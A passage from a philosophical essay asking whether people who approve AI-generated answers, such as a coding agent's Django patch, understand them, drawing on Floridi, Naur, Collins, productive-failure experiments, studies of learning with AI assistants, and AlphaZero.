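The philosopher Luciano Floridi has tried to work out what a maker knows that other people don't. *What a maker's knowledge could be* (Floridi, 2016) gives an example in which Alice puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. Bob has to taste it or ask her to find out whether it is sweet, but Alice already knows because she sweetened it. In another example, Alice moves a chess pawn while Bob watches, and Bob tells Carol, who is in another room. All three now have the same information, but they differ in how they can account for it. Carol can only repeat the message, Bob can say that he saw the move, and Alice can say that she made it and explain the strategy behind it.

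Floridi argues that Alice knows where the pawn is because she put it there, not because she saw herself move it. If she were playing by correspondence and never saw Bob's board, she would still know where the pawn was on it.

Floridi's most obvious examples of maker's knowledge are statements that make themselves true, such as an employer's "you are fired". "Approved" is also such a statement, so the engineer who approves the Django patch has a maker's knowledge that it is approved. But she didn't write the repair, so her knowledge of what it does is like Bob's if she watched the tests run, and like Carol's if she only read the agent's summary.

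Floridi's examples are about knowing that something is so. Alice may not know why sugar tastes sweet, but she knows what she was trying to do and why she chose this move over others. That kind of knowledge helps anyone who later has to change a design, and nobody on the engineer's team has it when an agent designed the repair.

Floridi came closer to an account of understanding in an earlier paper, *A defence of constructionism* (2011), where he argued that people know something when they can build it, or at least reproduce or model it, and can connect the result with whatever accounts for it. Like Feynman's claim, this one is about ability, but it also excludes someone who can build a thing without knowing how it works.

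### The team that inherited a compiler

The computer scientist Peter Naur cared about who made a program because he had seen what happens when its makers leave. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two groups of programmers. Group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave Group B the full program with notes, extensive written discussion of its design, and personal advice.

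Group B was highly motivated, but in several important cases it proposed additions that made no use of facilities the compiler already had, even though the documentation discussed them at length. These additions would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design. Each time, Group A saw this immediately and suggested a simple solution that fitted the existing structure.

With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in the same organisation later took it over without guidance from group A. About ten years after the original work, a member of group A found that the old structure was still visible, but all sorts of additions had made it ineffective.

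Naur concluded that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, and that the written program is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do a thing intelligently and can also explain it, argue about it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it deals with and justify why the piece is written that way. She can also change the program to meet a new demand, because she sees how the demand resembles what the program already does. Naur thought that rules could not capture these resemblances, just as they could not capture the taste of a wine.

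He also pointed out that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, only some of which fit the design. In the Django case, an engineer could add a special rule to the launcher for when the database is PostgreSQL and the set is empty. The console would work and the tests would pass, but the next database with the same fault would need another special rule.

In the compiler story, group B wrote the proposals and group A reviewed them, but only the reviewers understood the compiler. So people can produce proposals for a system without understanding it, even with excellent documents in front of them. The story doesn't show that people can review well if they have never made anything, since group A had written the original compiler.

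Naur thought newcomers could acquire the theory of a program by working closely with people who already had it, much as a music student has to play an instrument under supervision. He called getting the theory from the documents alone "strictly impossible", but a few lines later he made the more plausible claim that programmers should rarely attempt it, because it is expensive and may produce a different theory from the original authors' own.

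His evidence also can't separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of spending years with it. In his other example, programmers who had worked full-time on an industrial monitoring system since its design stage found faults using little more than the program text and what they knew. Groups that ran individual installations regularly got stuck despite having the documentation and full guidance. Nobody compared people who had written the system with people who had studied it for just as long.

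### Flute players and dinner guests

Other philosophers have thought that the user knows more than the maker. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that how good a tool is depends on its use, so the person who uses it is the one who finds out. The workers in leather and brass who make a bit and reins hardly know the right form for them, but the horseman does. Similarly, the flute player knows which flutes are good, and the flute-maker gets only correct belief by listening to him.

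Aristotle gives similar examples in *A Treatise on Government*, a translation of his *Politics*, while discussing whether ordinary citizens can judge public affairs as well as experts can. He says that the head of a household judges a house better than its builder, a steersman judges a tiller better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. He limits this claim to arts whose products people outside the craft can understand.

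The flute player can do more than the wine taster who couldn't give reasons. She can tell the maker what is wrong with a flute and what kind to make next, even if she doesn't know why moving a hole changes the note. She understands the problem a flute has to solve, but may not understand why a particular flute solves it. Similarly, an engineer who uses the database console every day could know better than any agent what a repair has to achieve.

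However, Plato's player got this knowledge by playing, and many approvers never use what they approve. Use also reveals only some faults. The householder will notice a leaking roof, but he probably won't notice a beam that will give way in ten years, and a builder might.

### A sociologist among physicists

The sociologist Harry Collins has tested how far a person can get without doing the work. In 1972 he first interviewed scientists searching for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. In Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions* he says of their physics, "I can talk it, but I can't do it." He and his colleague Robert Evans call this ability interactional expertise, which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes as fluency in the specialists' language. They contrast it with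 contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to papers or help build the apparatus. But he thought that he understood enough to make reasonable technical judgements, and that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position. To test his understanding, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second gravitational-wave physicist answered. Nine other specialists read the two sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two thought that his answers were the physicist's.

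By 2015 Collins had been spending less time in the field for several years, so he took a harder test. It had eight new questions, and more people answered them. The markers scored each answer from one to four without knowing who wrote it, so the highest possible total was 32. The table gives the average totals.

| Who answered | Marked by four specialists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
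|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins far above the astronomers and astrophysicists, who had physics training and worked near the experts. This counts strongly against the claim that only makers understand, though few people took part. The questions also suited him, because most asked for an explanation, such as whether a single detector could locate a signal's source in the sky, and none required a long calculation.

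The markers' scores are also some evidence for P2, the premise that telling good candidates from bad ones takes a grasp of what makes them good. The two social scientists who didn't know Collins's work gave everyone about the same total. Collins marked roughly as the specialists did, except that he was generous to his own answers. He argues that recognising a right answer is nearly as good a sign of understanding as giving one. A later result points the other way, since a physicist from a different specialty gave the gravitational-wave physicists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins found this puzzling and suspected the marker was responding to style.

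Collins also made a mistake on a question about why a future detector would be built underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the slight gravitational pull of air moved by the wind, and that the physicists had got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that the effect of the air was small and that ripples in the ground were the serious problem. An approver with outdated knowledge could likewise reject good answers with complete confidence.

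### How people find a claim and how they justify it

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone thinks of an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish whether it is right. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she still has to test it in the laboratory, and the dream is not evidence for or against it.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses this distinction to defend scientists who work with neural networks that nobody can interpret. He argues that they needn't know how a network reached its output if they use the output only as a clue and then justify their claim by other means.

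His first case is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give about 25%. They then measured which geometric properties affected the predictions most, and three stood out. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found knots that broke their first guess, corrected it, and proved that for every knot K of a type called hyperbolic,

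|2 × signature(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here c is a fixed number, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. Anyone who doubts the theorem can read the proof, which doesn't mention the network.

The other case is about predicting where aftershocks occur. The best theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. They had not thought any of these relevant. Duede says this finding greatly improved their theoretical understanding. The network may not have been necessary, since Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed in 2019 that a formula with two adjustable numbers does equally well.

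Duede accepts that opacity is still a problem when scientists treat the network's output as the finding itself. Apart from that case, his argument seems right, and it also applies to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the checkers established as correct without knowing how Claude found it.

What holds for justification may not hold for understanding. People can rely on a justification they have never followed, as programmers can with Miller's test for primes, but each person has to gain understanding for herself. A justification may also leave a claim unexplained, as when multiplying out brackets proves the two-squares formula.

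Understanding, like justification, does not depend on how a discovery was actually made. A reader can reconstruct the plan of Euclid's proof without knowing how Euclid came up with it.

Duede's cases are also weaker evidence about approvers than they seem. The people who came to understand more had done much of the work themselves, using hints from the networks. The mathematicians invented the slope, corrected their own guess and proved the theorem, and the geophysicists searched for the three quantities. An approver who receives a complete patch or proof hasn't done that kind of work, so these cases can't show how much she will understand.

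### A cook, an inventor, a critic and a student

A cook has baked soda bread hundreds of times from a recipe that uses buttermilk. One day she has only ordinary milk, and the loaf hardly rises, because baking soda needs an acid to release its gas and the buttermilk had supplied it. She can't explain what went wrong, and she doesn't know that a spoonful of vinegar would have fixed it.

A defender of makers could say that the cook only followed instructions, and that the real maker was whoever invented the recipe. *Summary of "Programming as Theory Building"* (Sweigart, 2025) uses a similar comparison to explain Naur's view that programming is nothing like following a cake recipe. The reply is fair, since originating an answer does include the search and reasoning behind it. But then the reasoning is what matters, and a person may be able to follow that without having made anything.

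Inventors can also fail to understand what they invent. In 1856 William Perkin, an eighteen-year-old chemistry student, was trying to make the malaria drug quinine from a coal-tar chemical and got a purple dye, mauve, instead. He saw that it was valuable and built a factory to produce it. Perkin had invented the process and knew how to make the dye, but neither he nor anyone else at the time understood why the process gave that colour. The dye depended on impurities in his starting material that he had no way of knowing about, and chemists didn't get its structure right until 1994.

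A critic who has never painted is nearly the reverse. She can say why a portrait looks unbalanced, predict that a darker window would bring the face forward, and tell the painter which part to redo, but she couldn't paint it herself. Whether she is a counterexample to Q1 depends on what counts as producing an answer. If describing the repair counts, she produces answers regularly and lacks only the skill to carry them out. In painting, that skill is a large part of the work, and the painter may find that her suggestion fails when he tries it. In programming, it matters less than it used to. An engineer who tells an agent to make the launcher pass None has done most of the thinking, even if the agent writes all the code.

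A student learns Euclid's proof from a book and reuses its plan to prove a similar result. She is the most difficult case for anyone who thinks that understanding an answer requires having made it, because she understands Euclid's proof if anyone does. If understanding it required having found it, perhaps nobody since Euclid has understood it. A defender of that view could reply that she made the second proof herself, but she could do that only because she already understood the first.

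### Having made an answer and being able to make one

A person who made something will always have made it, but she can stop understanding it. Many programmers have opened a file they wrote years ago and been unable to follow it. This, together with the case of the student who understands a proof she didn't find, seems to me a decisive objection to the stronger claim.

The arguments that understanding requires making the answer mostly support a claim about being able to make it, rather than having made it. Feynman wrote about what he could create, Floridi's earlier paper is about being able to build, and newcomers can acquire what Naur calls the theory of a program. Even Vico needed historians who could remake the past in thought. Floridi's coffee example does depend on Alice having put the sugar in, but it explains only how she knows that the coffee is sweet.

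"Able to make" can still mean two things. It might mean being able to find the answer without help, or being able to work it out again after seeing it and change it when the problem changes. The second is the more reasonable reading of Q1, because the student almost certainly couldn't have found Euclid's proof without help, and hardly any of the mathematicians who understand Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could have found that one. The second is also the ability that Feynman's other line describes.

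Philosophers who identify understanding with knowing the right explanation would say that even this ability is usually a sign of understanding but not required for it. Their case is good for the ability to produce an answer from nothing, since an engineer may understand a patch she could never have written. It is much harder to imagine someone who understands the patch but can't adapt it at all, or say what would happen if a condition changed. If she could only repeat the explanation, she would be like the boy who heard from the fire chief about the faulty wiring. So Q1 is plausible if it requires only the ability to rework and adapt an answer, but too strong if it requires the ability to originate one.

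Read this way, Q1 doesn't require an approver to have any particular history, so the argument against her depends on Q2, the premise that people acquire and keep this ability only by producing answers. Naur gives Q2 some support, because he thought newcomers had to do the work under guidance. Collins learned from conversation and never did any physics, but his case doesn't refute Q2, because he spent years producing answers aloud to physicists who could correct him. He argued with them over lunch, played devil's advocate and occasionally made suggestions, one of which they took up. Someone who approves patches alone at her desk doesn't get that practice.

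## What people learn from making an answer and from studying a given one

According to premise Q2, people both acquire and keep the ability to rework and adapt answers only by producing answers. The claim about keeping it needs different evidence, on whether practised professionals lose the ability. The claim about acquiring it is easier to test, because researchers can give one group of learners a problem, show another group an answer, and then compare what the groups can do. They have run such experiments for about half a century, mostly with word lists and school mathematics, and more recently with AI.

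The studies' findings depend a good deal on what they measure. Immediate performance is how well someone does during the task, often with help. Retention is what they can still do later without help, and transfer is whether they can use what they learned on a different problem. The engineer with her three patches did very well on immediate performance, since the console worked within half an hour, but that is no evidence of retention or transfer.

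### Supplying a word

In 1978 the psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf gave people pairs of related words to remember. Some people read complete pairs, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter f, and had to supply a word with a similar meaning. Those who supplied the words remembered them better than those who only read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. In 2007 Sharon Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who supplied the words would do better than about 66% of those who read them.

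This supports a weak version of Q2, but only for retention. Everyone in the experiment already knew the word "fast", and supplying it didn't help them understand why anything is true. An engineer who writes "return None" herself will probably remember it longer than one who reads it in a patch, but either could remember it without knowing what it is for.

### Failing before the lesson

Experiments on a teaching method called productive failure come closer to measuring understanding. Students try to solve a problem before anyone has taught them how, usually fail, and then have a lesson on it. Manu Kapur, the education researcher who developed the method, often asked students to work out which of several footballers scored most consistently.

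A small version of the task shows what students can learn from failing at it. Ana scored 10, 14, 10 and 14 goals in four seasons, and Ben scored 8, 10, 14 and 16, so both averaged 12. A natural first idea is to add up how far each season was above or below the average. This gives −2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0 for Ana and −4 − 2 + 2 + 4 = 0 for Ben, so it doesn't distinguish them. Students might instead add up the changes from one season to the next, ignoring the signs. Ana then gets 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 and Ben gets 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, which makes Ben look steadier. But the order of the seasons shouldn't matter, and if Ana had scored the same goals in the order 10, 10, 14, 14, her total would have been 4.

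The mean absolute deviation avoids both problems by averaging each season's distance from the average, ignoring the sign. It is 2 for Ana and 3 for Ben. The standard deviation squares the distances, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives 2 for Ana and about 3.2 for Ben. A student who has tried the two bad ideas knows what would go wrong if someone left out part of the formula. This is similar to knowing the plan of Euclid's proof, which gives each step a purpose.

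Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, compared two classes, with 74 boys aged 14 and 15 in total, at a Singapore school. One class spent two lessons inventing measures of consistency in groups of three, then had two lessons of teaching. Each group produced about seven measures, but none found the standard deviation. The other class was taught first, then solved more practice problems and did homework as well. Afterwards, both classes scored 8.7 out of 10 on calculating a standard deviation. On questions about evaluating flawed measures, the class that had invented measures first scored 6.1 and the other class 3.0.

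The researchers compared whole classes, so some of that gap could have come from differences between the classes. Kapur's later paper, *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014), describes two experiments with random assignment. Again, the students who had tried the problem first did better on conceptual understanding and transfer but no better on procedure.

*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) reviews a similar comparison of 133 students who took their test the day after the lessons. The test included transfer questions on normalization (putting scores from different scales on a common scale), which nobody had taught them. Those who had tried the problem first did better on these questions too. Students who had invented more measures also learned more. This fits the idea that inventing measures teaches people something, but students who were going to learn more anyway might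 also have had more ideas.

Other evidence generally favors trying a problem before the lesson, but the advantage is modest and not entirely dependable. Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) and found an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations, with a likely range of 0.20 to 0.51. The advantage was larger where teachers had followed Kapur's method closely, but children in the second to fifth grades did better with the lesson first.

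Loibl and Rummel (2014), in *Knowing what you don't know makes failure productive*, had also found an advantage, particularly when the lesson built on students' own mistakes. Ten years later, in *Can failure be made productive also in Bayesian reasoning?*, Loibl and Leuders looked for both effects in learning to revise a probability in light of new evidence, but found neither.

Productive failure also supports Q2 less than it first appears to. Kapur's students produced only wrong answers, and their teacher then gave them the right one. So people can come to understand an answer that someone else supplies, and trying and failing first can help. In the Django case, the engineer could spend ten minutes on the fault before opening the agent's patches.

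### Studying a correct solution

Other researchers have defended showing students the answer. In 1985 John Sweller and Graham Cooper taught students to rearrange equations, for example to solve (a + b)/c = d for a. Some students solved every practice problem themselves. Others studied a worked example, with each step written out, and then solved a similar problem. The students who studied worked examples spent less time practising, and afterwards solved problems of the same form faster and with fewer errors. They had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

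Sweller's explanation is that beginners searching for a solution have little attention left for noticing how the problem works. Those who read a solution have the attention to spare but may not use it. Michelene Chi and colleagues found in 1989 that the students who got the most out of worked examples in physics explained the steps to themselves, saying why each one was allowed or what it achieved. This could have meant only that good students talk more, so in 1994 Chi's group asked 14 eighth-graders to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained the text and by 22 among those who read it twice.

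Self-explanation may also help with transfer, where Sweller and Cooper's students had gained nothing. *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2021) describes experiments in which Inga Glogger-Frey and colleagues had some students invent a solution before a lesson and others study a correct one and explain it to themselves. On a delayed transfer test, the students who had explained the given solution did better than those who had invented one. In a similar comparison, Likourezos and Kalyuga found no difference on a delayed transfer test. Neither result fits the claim that people acquire understanding only by producing answers.

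In 2001 Slava Kalyuga and colleagues taught trade apprentices to program industrial control circuits. Beginners learned more from worked examples, but as they gained experience, they came to learn more from solving problems. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The usual explanation is that an experienced learner already knows what the example explains but still has to put effort into reading it. If the same holds for code, a newcomer to Django could learn a lot from a well-explained patch, while an experienced Django developer might learn more by writing one herself.

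### Making attempts or judging someone else's

A worked example gives a correct answer and explains the reasons for it, whereas an approver often has several candidate answers of uncertain quality. The closest comparison comes from experiments in which some students attempt a problem and others look at someone else's attempts. Education researchers call the second arrangement vicarious failure.

Kapur and Bielaczyc ran one such study with 54 boys in two classes. One class invented measures of consistency as before. The other received seven measures that earlier students had invented, each on its own sheet and rewritten by the researchers to be easy to follow. Working in groups, these students judged whether each measure was good, gave reasons, and then ranked all seven. A teacher and an assistant checked that they understood what they were reading. Both classes then had the same lessons on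 the standard deviation.

Ten years later, Hartmann and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 16-year-olds at five German schools, assigning students individually at random. They excluded some students, for reasons such as leaving the final test blank, which left 173. One group worked on the football problem for 45 minutes. A second watched a video that showed another student's handwriting as she worked on it and thought aloud, and a third saw only pictures of her finished attempts. All three groups had a lesson on the mean absolute deviation within a week. The table gives the average scores from both experiments.

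| Experiment | What students did before the lesson | Calculation | Conceptual questions | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapur and Bielaczyc | Made attempts | 9.60 out of 10 | 4.77 out of 10 | 7.50 |
| Kapur and Bielaczyc | Judged and ranked other students' attempts | 9.43 out of 10 | 3.44 out of 10 | 5.08 |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Made attempts | 2.26 out of 5 | 2.24 out of 7 | Not tested separately |
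| Hartmann and colleagues | Watched another student make attempts | 2.55 out of 5 | 3.03 out of 7 | Not tested separately |
| Hartmann and colleagues | Saw another student's finished attempts | 2.42 out of 5 | 2.52 out of 7 | Not tested separately |

In Singapore, the makers scored higher on conceptual questions and transfer. In Germany, the students who watched the video scored higher than the makers on conceptual questions, by a little over half a standard deviation. How students had prepared made no significant difference to how well they did on calculation in either country.

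Further experiments haven't settled whether people learn more from making an answer than from studying someone else's. In Kapur's 2014 paper, students who attempted the problem themselves again did better than those who evaluated other people's attempts, although the evaluators still did better than students who had the lesson first. He also found an advantage for students who made their own attempts among 136 eighth-graders at two Singapore schools, but he had presented some of those data in 2011, so this isn't a wholly separate confirmation. In *Productive versus vicarious failure* (Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel, 2022), students who attempted a problem and students who saw someone else's attempts learned equally well.

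### Why the results differ

In the 2021 experiment, the students who saw only pictures didn't do significantly worse than the other two groups combined. Hartmann and colleagues had expected the video to help because it showed what the other student was trying to do. Kapur's evaluators saw only finished attempts, and might have missed the thinking that makes a failure instructive. Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020), in *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, also found that watching the whole process prepared students no better than seeing the result. It helped more if students felt that the person they were studying was like them.

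A more likely reason is that the German makers produced few measures. Kapur's students worked in groups of three and produced about seven measures per group. The Germans worked alone in a classroom of about twenty, where they could stop trying without anyone noticing, and they averaged three. Their best measures typically had one of the four features that the right answer needs. The student in the video had produced six measures, and her best one had two of the features. So the watchers had more and better attempts to learn from than the makers did. But the German makers who produced more or better measures didn't learn noticeably more than the rest, which weakens this explanation too.

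The test was also fairly crude. Its four conceptual questions didn't consistently measure the same thing, so the exact size of the German result is somewhat uncertain.

Among the German students, watching helped more than making only for those who scored at least about 4.5 out of 10 on a test of basic skills, such as reading graphs and working out averages. Watchers with more of this prior knowledge learned considerably more, but it made little difference for makers. This is compatible with the expertise reversal effect, although it looks like the opposite. Kalyuga's experienced apprentices already knew most of what the examples taught, whereas the better-prepared German students knew enough to follow the attempts and see what was wrong with them, but didn't yet know the answer.

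In Germany, the one clear effect of making an answer was that people became more aware of gaps in their knowledge than either group that had looked at someone else's work. This awareness didn't predict how much they learned from the lesson that followed, but someone who approves an answer gets no lesson, so if she doesn't notice that she is missing something, she has no reason to look for it.

The main reason for caution in applying these findings to approvers is that every student in these experiments eventually heard a teacher explain what was wrong with the bad attempts and why the right answer was better. The students who judged or watched were preparing for that explanation, and nobody tested what they would have understood without it. The engineer who ranks three patches usually gets no such explanation, only a message that the tests have passed.

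### Developers learning with an AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who had no teacher. All of them used Python every week, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. InfoQ (2026) describes them as mostly junior engineers, though more than half had been coding for seven years or longer.

The participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. In one they wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run. In the other they fetched a set of records and dealt with any that were missing. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to either task on request. Then, without AI, everyone took a quiz on Trio.

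The AI slightly improved immediate performance. Everyone who had it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but the average time saved was too small to rule out chance. The difference was clearer on the quiz, where people who had used the AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that approvers need.

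Shen and Tamkin think the people without AI learned from their mistakes. The median person in that group ran into three errors and had to fix them, compared with one error in the AI group. Some of those errors come from misunderstanding how Trio works, so nobody could fix them without learning something about it. The explanation is plausible and resembles Kapur's, but the researchers didn't control how many errors each person encountered.

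They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
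| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. Five of them took code from the AI and asked it to explain, and they averaged 75% without writing the answer themselves. If Q2 were true, these people should have done badly. But there were very few of them, and they chose how to work, so people who ask for explanations might have scored well anyway.

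People who copied out the AI's code by hand took longer than people who pasted it, but their quiz scores were about the same, so typing seems to have made no difference. Whatever the people without AI gained from writing code probably didn't come from typing it.

According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would have remembered a week later. It also didn't ask them to write code or build something new with Trio. A person who chats with an assistant still has to decide what to ask for at each stage. Coding agents need less from the user, and Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with them.

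### A thousand students and a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot on a much larger scale in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised on their own, some with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints but not the answer.

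The results KQED reports show that students' performance during practice can be a misleading guide to how much they learn. Students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but did 17% worse on a later test of the same topic. Students with the hinting version solved 127% more practice problems than those who worked alone, but did no better on the test.

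Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had tried to use the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch". Hints removed the harm, apparently because students still had to do some of the work. But students who got hints didn't learn more than those who practiced without a chatbot, even though they did far better during practice.

The students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and this included the high achievers. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment judged their learning somewhat better, since those who worked without AI reported learning more and did learn more. Several who used AI said they felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio works.

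FutureEd says a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

An impressive case of learning from a machine's answers involves people who were already very good at producing their own. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether people could learn ideas from it that human players had never developed.

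AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in those numbers that went with a particular plan, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that appeared to contain something missing from human games. They also tried teaching each concept to another AI program that lacked it, and dropped those that didn't help the program choose moves. For each remaining concept, they found chess positions in which it mattered.

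In one such position, most players would capture with a rook and keep attacking on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only plan that kept its advantage.

Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions of this kind, saw what AlphaZero would have played, and then tried again. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves than before. Their comments suggested that they understood its plans and didn't just remember its moves. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words, and relied on the players to work them out from examples.

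The study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier scores, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from AlphaZero's moves and how much from practice with unusual positions. Players could also match AlphaZero's choice without fully understanding it. Still, they seem to have worked out a reason from the answer alone, which is what Vico thought historians could do and what mathematicians are now trying to do with the Riemann proof. They could do it because they had spent most of their lives finding their own moves. Like the boxer who needs one sentence about left-handers, they were well prepared to learn from a given answer, whereas a beginner would probably learn very little from the same queen move.

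### What the successful students of given answers had in common

The people who learned most from answers they hadn't made usually had to work out why the answer was as it was, or why it differed from what they had expected. Chi's eighth-graders explained each sentence, and Glogger-Frey's students explained each step. The two developers with the highest scores questioned the AI about code it had already written. The grandmasters had chosen their own moves before they saw AlphaZero's, so they could compare the two. The German students who watched the video may also have been reasoning this way, but nobody recorded what they were thinking.

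Judging answers doesn't always teach people as much as making their own. Kapur's evaluators had to rank seven attempts and give reasons, which is far more than most approvers do, but they still learned less than students who had made their own attempts. In his 2014 experiment, though, the evaluators understood the concept better than students who had only been taught it first.

So the first half of Q2 is false as stated. People can gain enough understanding from answers that others produced to do well on a delayed transfer test. A weaker claim still holds: people learn little from an answer unless they do some of the reasoning themselves, and attempting the problem is a fairly reliable way to get them to do that.

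A defender of Q2 could reply that explaining a step, or predicting a move before seeing it, is a way of producing answers. The reply has some merit, since an explanation answers the question why. But the argument against approval also depends on Q3, the premise that approvers produce no answers, and the reply makes Q3 much harder to defend. If explanations count as answers, an engineer who works out why the PostgreSQL patch is incomplete has produced one, even if she never edits a line. The argument would then apply only to people who approve without explaining or predicting anything.

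There may be many such people, because explaining takes time and the benefit doesn't show up in the finished work. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to finish as quickly as possible. The four developers who just pasted in the AI's code took 19.5 minutes on average, against about 23 for those who worked without it. All four completed both tasks, so an employer who counted only completed tasks would have had no reason to prefer anyone else.

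## What ranking and editing add to bare approval

Premise Q3 of the argument against approvers is that they produce no answers. But the engineer with the Django fault chose among three patches, combined two of them and corrected an old test. If choosing or editing is a way of producing an answer, Q3 is false of her and the argument doesn't apply to her. Several eminent people have thought that inventing is mostly choosing.

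### Invention as choice

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré wrote that "invention is discernment, choice." Anyone can combine known ideas in new ways, he pointed out, but the possible combinations are infinite and most are of no interest. A creative mathematician makes the few useful ones.

Poincaré's main example was his own discovery of a family of functions that he named Fuchsian. He spent fifteen days trying, without success, to prove that no such functions could exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that some of the functions do exist. He suspected that his unconscious mind had formed a huge number of combinations, and that he became aware only of those that appealed to his sense of mathematical beauty.

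The mathematician Jacques Hadamard found the same view in the poet Paul Valéry, who wrote that "it takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to recognise what is valuable in them. Valéry credited genius mostly to the one who chooses. The two could be parts of one mind, or a coding agent and an engineer. Hadamard adds in a footnote that, according to St Augustine, the Latin *intelligo*, "I understand", means to "select among", though this etymology is not evidence that engineers who select answers understand the problem.

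In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell made choice part of a general theory of how people gain knowledge. He held that a creative thinker produces ideas without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do, a process he called blind variation and selective retention. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, stresses that "blind" doesn't mean random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is still blind in Campbell's sense if she has no idea which key fits.

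If Campbell is right, a thinker gains knowledge by selecting, as the engineer does when she ranks patches. But his theory is controversial. Many critics say that creative people's ideas are guided from the start, and the psychologist Robert Sternberg compared the theory to a conventional religious faith. Whether or not people's ideas are guided, the engineer's three patches were, because the agent had aimed all of them at the fault she reported. Much of the selecting was therefore over before she saw them.

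### What a shortlist leaves out

Poincaré doubted the word "choose" almost as soon as he had used it. It suggests a buyer looking through samples, he wrote, but a lifetime wouldn't be long enough for an inventor to examine every combination. The useless ones never enter the inventor's mind, so he is like an examiner who sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination.

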